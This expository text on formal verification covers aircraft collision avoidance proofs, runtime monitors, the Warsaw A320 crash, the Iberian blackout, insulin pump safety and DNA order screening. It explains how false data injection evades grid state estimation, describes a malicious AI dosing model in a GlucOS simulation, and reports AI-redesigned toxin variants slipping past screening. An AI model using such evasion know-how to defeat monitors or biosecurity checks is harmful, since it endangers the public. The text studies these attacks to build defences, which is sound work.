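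Suppose the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which is 25 feet per second. The team assumed that the pilot responds within 5 seconds and accelerates upward at g/4 or more, about 8 feet per second every second. To climb 100 feet from level flight, the aircraft then needs about 3 seconds to reach the required rate, gaining 39 feet, and about 2.5 seconds to gain the remaining 61 feet. So it is 100 feet higher roughly 10.6 seconds after the advice. If another aircraft approaches head-on at the same height, and the two close at 800 feet per second, the advice comes in time only if they are at least 9,000 feet apart.

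In general, let r be the horizontal distance between the aircraft, c their closing speed, and h the height of the other aircraft above one's own. Let n(t) be the least height that one's own aircraft can have gained on the other after t seconds if the pilot obeys. The advice to climb is safe if, for every t ≥ 0,

|r − ct| > 500 or n(t) − h > 100

The condition is that, at every moment, either the aircraft are far enough apart horizontally or the pilot's own is already far enough above the other. A pilot who climbs harder than necessary only gains more height, so the condition covers every way of following the advice. The theorem is that if ACAS X gives only advice that meets this condition, no near collision can occur in the model, however often the advice changes.

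*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) also gives the condition in a second form, without "for every t," that a computer can evaluate quickly, and proves the two forms equivalent. The proofs rely on Mathematica, a large commercial program, for facts about real numbers, so Mathematica is part of the trusted base.

The domain assumptions are more serious. They are that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant horizontal and vertical speed, that one's own aircraft does not turn, that ACAS X has exact data on all positions and speeds, and that the pilot obeys its instructions. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend although TCAS had instructed it to climb.

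*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes some of these limits by treating the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft makes its own decisions and may change its path. The theorem then applies to more encounters, but it still requires limits on how sharply the other aircraft can maneuver.

### What the comparison found

The table in the version called run 13 has 648,591,384,375 points, each a combination of distance, speeds, angle and earlier advice. The team checked every point and counted it as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the condition but some other advice met it. They found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the points, assuming the pilot responds after 3 seconds, and 15.6 billion assuming an immediate response.

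In one of them, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. One climbs at 3,000 feet per minute while the other, 1,200 feet higher, descends at the same rate. If both continue, they will pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. But the table's advice to the climbing aircraft is "do not climb." Its pilot levels off after gaining about 155 feet, the other keeps descending, and 22 seconds after the advice they pass only 67 feet apart vertically. The team traced the fault largely to poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the designers began to improve that part of the system.

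Most of the 15 billion counterexamples were probably less alarming, because ACAS X often begins with mild advice and strengthens it later, while the first theorem rejects any advice that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it forever. The 2016 paper therefore adds a theorem about advice that a later instruction can still correct. With this theorem, the number of counterexamples fell to between 31.6 million and 898.7 million, depending on the team's assumptions about pilots.

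Both figures assume that the pilot responds after five seconds. The lower one also assumes that the aircraft hardly changes its vertical speed before then. The higher one allows the aircraft to accelerate up or down at up to g/2 during that time, and allows the pilot to respond more sharply than necessary. The table and the theorem are the same in both cases, so the different assumptions about the pilot multiplied the number of suspect entries by 28. At another 11 to 14 billion points, no available advice met the condition. The condition is somewhat too strict, so a counterexample is a reason to look closer but does not prove that the aircraft would collide.

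ACAS X interpolates between the points of the table, so it can choose advice that is best at none of the surrounding points. The team did not check these cases and describes the comparison as a thorough test rather than a verification. The designers' simulations had independently found one of the faults reported in the 2016 paper. Simulation can include turns and noisy sensors, which the theorem excludes, but it covers only the encounters that someone runs.

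When designers change a model, they would normally have to prove it safe again. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, show how to carry a proof over. If the new model refines the old one, as seL4's C code refines its specification, the old safety theorem still holds. But even a small change that looks harmless can make a proof cover less than intended. Suppose someone adds a variable x, used nowhere else, and a step that continues only if x = 0 and then sets x to 1. Inside a loop, this step stops the second round, so a proof that the changed model never has a collision would cover only one round of advice.

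### Checking the model during operation

Jeannin and colleagues suggested using the safe regions in flight as well. Before ACAS X gave its advice to the pilot, a second program would check the advice against the proved condition and replace it if necessary. This program would be a runtime monitor, like the one that Said and Morio attached to Signal Desktop. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method that derives such monitors from the model, together with a proof that they are correct.

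For the braking car, one monitor would check the controller's decisions. Suppose the car is 30 meters from the obstacle at 20 m/s, with b = 8 and ε = 0.5, and the controller decides to coast. The condition for coasting requires 35 meters, so the monitor rejects the decision and brakes instead. Because the check comes before the action, the car still has room to stop. The controller can therefore be an unverified program, such as one that learned to drive from examples, since only the monitor and the emergency action need a proof.

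A second monitor would compare the car's motion with the equations. After a tenth of a second of braking at b = 8, the speed should have fallen from 20 to 19.2 m/s. If the sensors measure 19.6 m/s instead, the road permits only b = 4, and the proof no longer applies. The monitor detects this almost at once, but if the car began braking 25 meters from the obstacle, it now has 23 meters left and needs 48 to stop, so no emergency action can prevent a collision.

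Mitsch and Platzer accept this limit. Their fallback is provably safe only if the real motion stays within a known distance of the model, because no safety margin can cover unlimited deviation. A designer who expects wet roads can assume b = 4 from the start and brake at 50 meters, but then the proof depends on the road never being icy. The monitor also relies on periodic sensor readings, so it cannot detect a deviation that comes and goes between two readings, and an attacker may falsify the readings.

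A monitor's conditions are formulas about real numbers, which a computer can represent only approximately. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* points out that such formulas cannot simply run as code. If rounding turns a distance of 35.01 meters into 34.99, the car brakes unnecessarily. An error in the other direction lets an unsafe decision through, so turning the monitor into a program also requires a proof about the rounding.

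### The landing in Warsaw

On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw. One of the pilots and one passenger died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes the rules that governed the braking systems.

An A320 has three ways to slow down on the ground. Spoilers rise from the wings and destroy their lift, thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forward, and the wheels have brakes. Spoilers and reversers would be dangerous in flight, so the aircraft's computers unlocked them only after signs of a landing:

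- **Spoilers:** both main landing gear legs are compressed, each by a load of at least 6,300 kg, or the wheels on both legs turn faster than 72 knots.
- **Reversers:** both legs are compressed.

Other aircraft had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal. The wind had also shifted to a tailwind. The pilot banked right to counter a crosswind, and the right wheels touched the runway first. At that speed the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight, and the left landing gear did not compress until nine seconds later.

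| Seconds after first contact | Meters from the start of the runway | Ground speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | 170 | right wheels touch |
| 9 | 1,525 | 154 | left wheels touch, spoilers and reversers unlock |
| 11 | 1,680 | 148 | spoilers fully raised |
| 14 | 1,900 | 132 | reversers at full power |
| 31 | 2,800 | 72 | end of the runway |
| 34 | 2,890 | 58 | impact with an embankment |

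The wheel brakes had a separate requirement that the wheels turn fast enough. On a runway covered with water, tires can slide without gripping the surface, which pilots call aquaplaning. The brakes began to work only about four seconds after the left wheels touched. The pilots had been trying to brake since the first contact, and they could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

The investigators measured an average deceleration of about 2.1 m/s². When the left wheels touched down, the aircraft was moving at 79 m/s and had 1,275 meters of runway left. At that point v² was about 6,280 and 2bd about 5,360, so the condition v² ≤ 2bd was already false. Nine seconds earlier, v² was 7,650 and 2bd was 8,530, so the condition still held. By this rough calculation, the aircraft would have stopped on the runway if everything had worked from the first contact, though the brakes would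 have gripped less while the wings still carried so much of the weight.

The report describes no fault in the computers. They unlocked the systems when the conditions were met, as designed, and a proof that the software followed its rules would have succeeded. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the requirement R was that spoilers and reversers be available on the ground and locked in the air. The specification S mentioned only loads and wheel speeds. To get from S to R, the designers needed the domain assumption that an aircraft on the ground presses down on both legs or spins the wheels on both, but this was false for nine seconds in Warsaw.

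The commission mainly blamed the crew, who landed with a tailwind well above the permitted 10 knots and could have broken off the landing. It listed as contributing factors the locked braking systems and a flight manual that did not explain how much runway a faster landing needs. Proving R would at least have required someone to write the assumption down, so that a pilot or a tire engineer could have objected to it.

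Even then, the designers would have had no simple fix. If the system required only one compressed leg, the spoilers could rise while the other wing was still flying. The commission recommended that Airbus consider letting pilots release the spoilers and reversers in an emergency. Such an override would have helped in Warsaw, but safety would then depend on assuming that no pilot ever uses it in the air, instead of on an assumption about the wheels.

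## Power grids, false measurements and the 2025 Iberian blackout

The sensors on the A320 in Warsaw worked properly, but the designers inferred the wrong thing from the readings. Running a power grid takes far more inference, because nobody can measure every part of it at every moment. An attacker who falsifies the measurements can mislead the operators even if all their software is correct. Even with true measurements, operators only partly know how thousands of power plants, lines and rooftop solar panels will behave together.

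### Estimating the state of a grid

A control center needs to know the voltages across the grid and the power on each line, for example to judge whether the grid could survive the loss of a large generator. Meters report many of these quantities, but every reading contains a small error, and some meters fail. The center therefore collects more readings than it strictly needs and calculates the state that fits them best, which engineers call state estimation. A common simplified model is

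z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of unknown quantities, z the list of readings and e their errors. The matrix H gives the readings that perfect meters would show for any given x, and depends on the lines' connections and electrical properties. A program finds the estimate x̂ whose predicted readings, Hx̂, are closest to the actual ones. If the difference z − Hx̂ is too large, the program looks for a bad reading and discards it.

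Suppose two meters measure the power on the same line, in megawatts (MW), and the program raises an alarm if either reading is more than 5 MW from the estimate:

| Readings | Estimate | Distance of each reading from the estimate | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 102 | 101 | 1 | no |
| 130 and 102 | 116 | 14 | yes |
| 130 and 132 | 131 | 1 | no |

The program detects the error when one meter is wrong by 30 MW (second row), but not when both are (third row).

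Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general rule, which they had first presented in 2009. Let a be the list of false amounts that an attacker adds to the readings. If a = Hc for some list c, the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and therefore

(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The error test gives the same result for the false readings as for the true ones, however large c is. The false readings are the ones the meters would have shown if the grid's state had really changed by c, so a program that has only the readings and the equations cannot distinguish the false change from a real one.

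A machine-checked proof that the program finds the best estimate would still be valid during such an attack, but the program would be computing that estimate from false data. Inferring the grid's true state from the estimate requires the domain assumption that bad readings disagree with good ones. This assumption is reasonable for broken meters but not for an attacker who knows the equations.

Such an attack is not easy, because the attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which changes with every repair and outage, and alter several meters, many of them in guarded substations. Liu and colleagues add that experienced operators may notice something is wrong, and that the linear equations become inaccurate for large grids.

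### Protected meters and independent checks

One defense is to protect some of the meters so well that an attacker cannot change their readings. Let H_P be the rows of H that belong to the protected meters. A false change escapes the test completely only if it leaves those meters alone, which requires

H_P c = 0

If the protected readings alone determine the whole state, the only solution is c = 0, so no such change exists. This is a theorem, and a computer can check it for a particular grid. The guarantee requires at least as many protected meters as unknown quantities, and someone has to repeat the check whenever the layout changes.

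On the line with two meters, protecting one is enough to limit an attacker to a small error. If the protected meter reads 100 MW, the attacker can raise the other reading to 110 MW at most, because beyond that both readings are more than 5 MW from the estimate. The estimate therefore always stays within 5 MW of the protected reading.

The word "protected" stands for another domain assumption. Verified software in the meter and a verified protocol for sending its readings could rule out many ways of tampering with the numbers. But an attacker can also interfere with what the sensor measures, which engineers call sensor spoofing. Holding a lamp to a thermometer produces a false temperature, which the thermometer's software may then encrypt, sign and send correctly. Satellite navigation receivers have the same weakness, since a nearby transmitter can imitate the satellites' signals and give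 a ship or drone a false position.

The usual defence against false measurements is to measure the same quantity in ways that depend on different physical effects, so that one false signal does not affect them all. A drone can compare its satellite position with its measured acceleration and air pressure. A grid operator can install phasor measurement units, which directly measure some of the angles that the estimator would otherwise infer. However, these units need a precise clock and often get the time from satellites.

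By a simple theorem, if at most one of three sensors is false, the middle reading is either true or lies between two true ones. A proof can show that a program picks the middle reading, but not that an attacker will reach only one sensor. That depends on where the sensors are and what they have in common.

### April 28, 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power on April 28, 2025, and no attacker appears to have been involved. The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage report says* reports that Damian Cortinas, board chair of ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, said nothing in the investigation pointed to a cyberattack. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost electricity and that the outage lasted up to 16 hours in parts of Spain. The article summarizes the 472-page final report by a panel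 of 49 experts, which ENTSO-E published in March 2026.

The blackout was the first in Europe to begin with voltage that was too high. In an alternating-current grid, some power, called reactive power, flows back and forth between the lines and the equipment without doing any work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines produce it and raise the voltage. Operators keep the balance with power plants and with shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power.

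In the half hour before the blackout, power on the grid twice began to swing back and forth. The voltage dipped during the swings, and operators disconnected some shunt reactors to raise it. Operators in Spain and France stopped the swings by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting lines, which left the lines more lightly loaded and also raised the voltage. The times and losses below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing for journalists, and from Power Magazine.

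| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | large solar and wind plants reduce output by about 500 MW; smaller ones reduce output or disconnect (208 MW); net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | a transformer near Granada disconnects, and 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | plants in several provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
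| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | the alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | the last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

Most wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output. For example, a plant that absorbs 20 units while producing 100 MW absorbs only 10 when its output falls to 50 MW, and none after it disconnects. Each loss of output therefore raised the voltage, and the higher voltage caused more plants to disconnect. Spanish rules at the time required plants to run this way, so they made the problem worse while operating as required.

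Other plants did not follow the rules. At some, protection equipment disconnected the plant at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, or without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass. Several large conventional generators delivered the required reactive power less than 75% of the time, and the rules imposed no penalty for this. The panel could not explain why the 208 MW of smaller plants reduced output or disconnected.

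Reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was in use. Operators switched reactors by hand, and the voltage rose too fast for them to connect the rest.

Both countries also had automatic defenses that disconnect some consumers when the grid's frequency drops, a sign of too little generation. They worked as designed, and a proof that they met their specification would have succeeded. But their designers had not planned for a cascade that started with high voltage.

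The official scale for classifying grid incidents had a similar gap. According to the extract from the final report in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a Spanish blog post, the voltage in Spain was more than 10% too high for 16 seconds. Under the scale, high voltage is a violation only after 30 seconds, so Spain had no voltage violation that day, and an alarm built to this definition would not have gone off.

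### Assumptions that someone would have had to vouch for

Suppose engineers had wanted to prove that the voltage never gets high enough to start such a cascade. Correct control software would have been a small part of the argument. They would also have needed assumptions like these about equipment that belongs to thousands of different owners:

| Assumption | Who could have vouched for it | April 28, 2025 |
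|---|---|---|
| Plants stay connected up to the required voltage | plant owners, by testing their protection settings | false at many plants |
| Conventional generators absorb the required reactive power | plant owners, and the grid operator from its measurements | false for several |
| Rooftop systems that disconnect at high voltage add up to no more than a known total | inverter manufacturers, in part | nobody was monitoring most of them |
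| Operators can connect enough reactors before the voltage gets too high | the grid operator, Red Eléctrica | false |

The first two could be checked in advance. The third was much harder to check because neither Red Eléctrica nor the local network companies could observe most of the small systems. The panel later found the link between high voltage and rooftop solar in data from two inverter manufacturers.

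An attempt at a proof would also have exposed two problems in the rules. First, Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts for short periods but required some plants to stay connected only up to that voltage, so the grid could be within its limit and still be about to lose plants. Second, under the fixed power factor rule, solar plants absorb less reactive power when they reduce their output, and the rule does not require anything else to absorb the difference. To cover the case in which many plants do this at once, a proof would have to assume that other equipment could absorb enough, fast enough. In the panel's simulations, more reserve capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more heavy rotating generators would not by themselves have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

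The panel did not assign blame, and the parties still dispute who was at fault. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the head of the utilities' association said Red Eléctrica had run the grid on the day of the blackout with the year's lowest level of conventional generation and had ignored earlier warnings about voltage. Spain's regulator is pursuing cases against both sides. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) lists the cases against Red Eléctrica's parent company and the utility Iberdrola among the three most serious.

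Since March 2026, Spanish wind and solar plants that pass Red Eléctrica's technical tests have been able to follow voltage instructions in real time. By late October, plants with 15 of a possible 32.5 gigawatts had passed, according to Acosta (2026), in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*. Passing shows only that a plant can follow the instructions under the test conditions. The regulator has also warned that nobody has fully tested the process for restarting the grid after a blackout, according to González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*.

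### Stability certificates

Engineers can prove some things about power grids much as they could prove that a ball will stay in a bowl. Friction keeps the ball's energy from rising, so if it starts with too little energy to reach the rim, it can never leave. The proof doesn't require calculating the ball's path.

The simplest grid for which this works has one generator connected to a very large network. Let δ be the angle by which the generator's rotor is ahead of the network and ω the speed at which that angle grows. Then

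δ′ = ω and mω′ = p − b sin δ − dω

where p is the power that drives the generator, b sin δ the power it delivers, m its inertia and d the damping. If δ keeps growing, the generator has fallen out of step. To rule this out, define an energy

V = ½mω² − b cos δ − pδ

and work out how fast it changes:

V′ = ω(p − b sin δ − dω) + bω sin δ − pω = −dω²

This is never positive, so V never rises. If p is half of b, the generator can run steadily at δ = 30°, the bottom of the valley in V, and the rim is at 150°. After a short circuit, the generator will return to 30° if it is still in the valley and V is below its value at the rim.

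A function like V, together with a proof that it never rises, is a stability certificate. Han, Xu and Zhang (2025) write in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* that the classical certificates extend easily to large grids but need simplifying assumptions, such as that lines lose no power. They also fail to certify many states from which the grid would recover.

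Researchers now train neural networks to find better energy functions. In *Neural-Analytic Energy Functions for Power System Stability Analysis* (Han, Xu and Zhang, 2026), a network learns a correction to a classical energy function. A solver then searches for a state in which the new function rises. If it finds one, the researchers add that state to the training data and train again. If the solver shows that no such state exists, up to a small tolerance, it has proved the function valid for that grid within the chosen limits.

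The proofs cover only small grids, with about 6 to 18 nodes. For grids of 50 nodes or more, the researchers checked large numbers of random states instead. They consider a guarantee for the larger grids "almost assured" by the small-grid proofs and the random checks together, but they have not proved it. The finished function also passed simulations of 1,000 faults on each of four other grids, the largest with 118 nodes.

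Their model assumes perfect voltage control. The researchers cite the Iberian blackout as a reason for better stability analysis, and say their method would also work with more complex models. But a certificate based on this model would rely on that assumption, and voltage control failed in Spain.

Large grids are hard to verify because a proof has to cover every combination of values their variables can take. *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026), which deals with railway power supply, uses a mesh of points. Suppose V′ is at most −0.5 at every mesh point, no state is more than 0.1 from a mesh point, and V′ changes by at most 4 per unit of distance. Then V′ is at most −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1 everywhere. Underestimating the bound of 4 would make the proof invalid. With ten mesh points per variable, three variables need a thousand points.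 A grid with 5 generators and 9 loads has 23 variables in Han and colleagues' model, so it would need 10²³ points.

Better methods avoid a uniform mesh. *Hyperlyve* (2026) divides the space into the regions on which a neural network is linear and checks each region exactly. It lists these regions more than 150 times faster than earlier tools. The paper also proves that this checking problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Another approach accepts a weaker guarantee for part of the space. *Expanding the Transient Stability Region of Attraction of Networked Grid-Interactive Inverters* (2026) studies a group of connected inverters, the electronic converters that link solar panels and batteries to the grid. It proves that the group recovers from any state in a core region and gives only probabilities of recovery outside it.

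### Certificates for one device at a time

A grid with thousands of inverters needs a stability certificate that does not require a model of the whole grid. One way to provide this is to show that no device can give out more energy than it has taken in and stored. If the lines cannot create energy either, the total energy cannot grow, however many devices there are. *Systematic SDP Search for Decentralized Stability Certificates* (2026) explains that conditions of this general kind need only a measurement of how each device responds at its terminals, so manufacturers can keep their control software secret.

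Most of these results cover small disturbances around a steady state, not a cascade in which plants disconnect. They also depend on how the lines are modelled. *Decentralized Stability Certificates for Interoperability in Power-Electronics-Dominated Power Systems* (2026) derives the stability conditions from several models of the same kind of grid. In the simplest model, where no power flows, the inverters don't have to meet any extra conditions. In the most detailed, the permitted settings depend on the resistance of nearby lines, the local voltage and the inverter's own filters. An engineer who relied on the simplest model could therefore approve settings that violate the conditions from the most detailed one.

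The conditions can also change during the day. In *Decentralized Stability Certificates in IBR-Dominated Grids* (2026), they depend on how heavily each line is loaded and on the flow of reactive power, both of which changed within minutes in Spain. An inverter that met its condition at noon might not have met it at 12:32. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it does not mean the grid is unstable.

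*Cluster-Based Distributed Small-Signal Stability Certificates for Grid-Forming Inverter Networks* (2026) proposes stability certificates for groups of inverters. The groups could follow the boundaries between regions, plant owners and control authorities, so each owner could vouch for its own group. Regulators might one day add such conditions to the rules for connecting to the grid, but they would also have to check that plants meet them. Before the blackout, Spain's rules already required each plant to stay connected up to a set voltage, but many owners had chosen other settings and nobody had corrected them.

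## Insulin pumps and the screening of DNA orders

Manufacturers know how they built the parts of a power grid, but nobody designed the human body, and two people can respond very differently to the same drug. An automated insulin pump still has a clear target, because doctors know roughly how much glucose, the sugar that cells use for energy, should be in the blood. Companies that make DNA to order have no such target, because they must refuse dangerous orders and nobody can write down exactly which pieces of DNA are dangerous.

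### Two units of insulin

People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin, the hormone that lets the body's tissues absorb glucose, so they have to take it as a drug. An automated system has a glucose sensor under the skin, a program that calculates a dose from the readings, typically every five minutes, and a pump that delivers the insulin. It is designed to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per deciliter of blood (mg/dL). Years above that range damage the eyes, kidneys and heart, while levels below it can cause seizures, coma or death within hours.

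The pump can add insulin but cannot remove it, so it cannot take back an excessive dose once glucose is low. Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues report in *Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control System* that a dose begins to act after about 20 minutes, has its greatest effect after about 90, and keeps working for four to six hours.

Suppose a person's glucose is 180 mg/dL and their pump's program expects each unit of insulin to lower it by 40. The pump delivers 2 units, which should bring the level to 100. If each unit actually lowers this person's glucose by 80, perhaps because they exercised that day, the same dose brings it to 20, which is life-threatening.

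To cover both sensitivities, a proof can use a range instead of a single number. Let G be the present glucose level and u the dose, and assume that each unit lowers glucose by at least a and at most b. The dose is safe if even the most sensitive person stays at 70 or above:

G − bu ≥ 70

It is effective if even the least sensitive person ends at 180 or below:

G − au ≤ 180

At a glucose level of 300, with a = 40 and b = 80, the most sensitive person can safely take at most 230/80 = 2.875 units. The least sensitive person needs at least 120/40 = 3 units, so no single dose is both safe and effective for everyone in the range.

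With a narrower range of 40 to 60, any dose from 3 to 3.8 units works for every value in the range. But if the patient's true value is 80, a dose of 3.5 units lowers glucose from 300 to 20. Widening the range to between 20 and 100 covers more people but limits the dose to 2.3 units, which leaves the least sensitive person at 254. The range has to include the patient's true value and still be narrow enough to permit treatment, and one range may not do both for all patients.

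Pumps ease this conflict by giving a little insulin, measuring again and adjusting. But each dose acts for hours, and people eat and exercise in the meantime, so a proof needs a model of how glucose changes over time.

### Models of the body

One of the simplest models, Richard Bergman's, has three variables. Its two main equations are

G′ = −(p + X)G + pG₀ + m and X′ = −qX + r(I − I₀)

Here G is blood glucose, I is blood insulin, and X measures how strongly the insulin is acting in the tissues. G₀ and I₀ are resting levels, and m is the glucose arriving from food. A dose of insulin first raises I. X then rises gradually, and G falls faster as X rises, which is why insulin acts late and for a long time. The constants p, q and r differ from person to person.

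Larger models add the gut, the liver and the kidneys. The Dalla Man model, with ten variables, underlies a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of some animal tests. Developers typically test a pump on 300 "virtual patients," each a set of values for the model's constants. Chen, O'Kelly and colleagues (2015), in *An Intraoperative Glucose Control Benchmark for Formal Verification*, point out that nothing guarantees that these 300 represent every real patient. Doctors would also need invasive experiments to measure most of a new patient's constants.

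The team therefore tried to verify a whole range of patients at once. It studied a rule for heart surgery in which staff measure glucose about every 30 minutes and adjust the patient's insulin or glucose. The researchers gave each of 18 constants a range wide enough to include everyone; the range for body weight was 0 to 300 kilograms. After 30 hours of computing, their tool had proved that glucose stays between 60 and 180 mg/dL for one hour of surgery, but it never finished the next step. With the constants fixed at a typical patient's values, the tool covered 3.5 hours of surgery in 16.4 hours. With narrow ranges around typical values for both the constants and the patient's initial state, it needed 8.1 hours.

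The researchers suggest dividing the full ranges into small pieces and verifying each piece. But even cutting each of 18 ranges in half produces 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations. At eight hours each, verifying them all would take the team's server about 240 years, and each piece would still be much larger than the narrow ranges the tool could handle.

Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model*, covered a 12-hour night, but for only one set of constants. The modeled patient eats a meal with 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate and starts at a glucose level between 120 and 160 mg/dL. A simple controller then chooses among five insulin rates every five minutes. The tool calculates a region that contains every state the patient could be in, and moves this region forward in time. The sensor may be wrong by 10 mg/dL either way, so a true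 level of 112 could read as anything from 102 to 122. Since the controller raises the rate at a reading of 120, the tool has to follow both the case where the rate rises and the case where it doesn't.

With one set of insulin rates, the proof ruled out glucose levels below 70 but not levels above 300. With higher rates, it ruled out both. Neither set of rates met the third goal of keeping glucose between 70 and 180 for the last two hours of the night. The model also leaves out exercise, long fasting, and the body's own defenses against low glucose. The researchers replaced the equations for digestion with a simpler curve to make the calculation manageable, but did not prove a limit on the difference between the two. They argued that the original equations were only an approximation, fitted to measurements from about 41 people.

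Sankaranarayanan and colleagues instead looked for failures, which let them test the actual control software, about 900 lines of code then in clinical trials. A search program chose meals, insulin doses and sensor errors that might make the software break one of ten rules, and it found violations of eight. In one case, sensor errors made the software's forecast wrong, and the pump resumed insulin while glucose was below 70. In another, the patient's glucose fell too low under automatic control but would have stayed above 80 without it.

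Sensor errors caused most of these violations. The search could set the error in each reading to any value up to 20 mg/dL, twice the limit in the proof about a night's sleep, and real sensors may never produce the patterns of error it found. A smaller limit would avoid unrealistic failures but might exclude errors that do occur. For one of the other two rules, the search ran 750 simulations without finding a violation, which does not prove that none exists.

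### When the body departs from the model

Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) built *GlucOS*, an insulin system that allows for errors in the model. Its main dosing function has 25 lines of code, compared with 1,192 for the same function in OpenAPS, an open-source system. The team translated the critical code into Dafny by hand and proved it correct there. This exposed nine bugs, all outside the core dosing algorithms, in places such as the user settings. The team checked the two versions of the code against each other with tests, so the translation is part of the trusted base.

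The software receives only the sensor's reading, but safety depends on the true glucose level. The proof therefore represents the true level with a variable that does not exist in the running program. It assumes that the reading differs from the true level by no more than the manufacturer's stated error.

GlucOS also lets users install an unverified AI model that predicts how much insulin they will need. A simple verified program calculates a dose from current readings, and the AI model may deliver at most three hours' worth of background insulin beyond what this program calculates. In simulations, the researchers used a malicious model that ordered ten times the right dose. Without the limit, all 21 virtual patients had dangerously low glucose the whole time. With it, they spent 78% of their time in the healthy range, compared with 88% for a non-malicious model.

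A runtime monitor, which the team calls a "biological invariant," compares the patient's glucose with the model's calculation. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than the model calculated, the pump stops. If this continues for two hours, the system alerts the patient and hands over control.

This would not necessarily save the person who received 2 units at 180 mg/dL. If the insulin acted evenly over four hours, the program would predict a fall of 20 mg/dL per hour and the actual fall would be 40. That difference is below the monitor's threshold, and both units would already be in the body. GlucOS also warns users when recent readings suggest that glucose will be low within 15 minutes, so that they can eat sugar. The remaining domain assumption is that the person is awake, notices the warning and has sugar at hand. By the time of the paper, only one person had used the full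 system, and six others had tried the warnings for two months.

A newer design, *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026), guarantees in advance that glucose stays within set bounds for every meal and every patient within stated limits, without measuring any patient's constants. The paper derives conditions for how large these limits can be. In simulations with varied patients, glucose never left the bounds. On a more detailed simulator with a different structure, the paper reports time in range "well above clinical targets," a weaker result than never leaving the range. A proof can cover differences between patients by allowing wider ranges for the constants, but this does not help if the model is missing an equation.

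### Matching a list and preventing harm

Laboratories order DNA by sending a company the sequence they want, written in the letters A, C, G and T. They need it for vaccines, cancer treatments and much of basic research, but someone could also use it to make a dangerous virus. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, write that members of an industry consortium voluntarily monitor an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. Screening software compares each order with a list of known hazards. Two different statements could describe what people want from it:

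| The program refuses every order that matches the list | The program refuses every harmful order |
|---|---|
| matches(s) implies refused(s) | harmful(s) implies refused(s) |
| "Matches" is a rule about letters, such as "some stretch of s is on the list" | "Harmful" concerns what s could do in living things and has no formal definition |
| A proof can cover every possible order | Nobody can state it precisely enough to prove |

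The proof on the left is about as hard as the one for the copy function. The program compares each stretch of the order in turn with the list. The invariant is that no stretch checked so far is on the list. The program accepts an order only if it reaches the end, so no order it accepts contains a listed stretch.

To prove the statement on the right, we would need a rule for determining what a sequence does. We have only the beginning of such a rule. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, and a standard table gives the amino acid for each triplet. The amino acids form a chain, which folds into a protein. AI programs can often predict the folded shape, but they learned to do so from examples and can be wrong. What the protein then does depends on the other molecules it meets. A change of one letter in a gene for hemoglobin causes sickle-cell disease, while many other one-letter changes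 have no noticeable effect. Proteins with quite different sequences can do the same job.

Even knowing everything a protein does would not settle whether an order for its gene is harmful. The gene for human insulin produces a protein that keeps millions of people alive, but the wrong dose can kill within hours. Whether an order for it is dangerous depends on who wants it and why, which the sequence doesn't show. Young argues from information theory, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, that any specification of an outside concept as ambiguous as "harm" must be incomplete.

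### AI-designed proteins

The difference between the two statements became a practical problem once AI programs could design proteins. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) tested whether screening software would recognize redesigned versions of known dangerous proteins. The researchers used open-source AI software to create more than 75,000 of these variants and gave them to four commercial screening systems, as heise online's *Study* reports. The systems failed to detect thousands of them.

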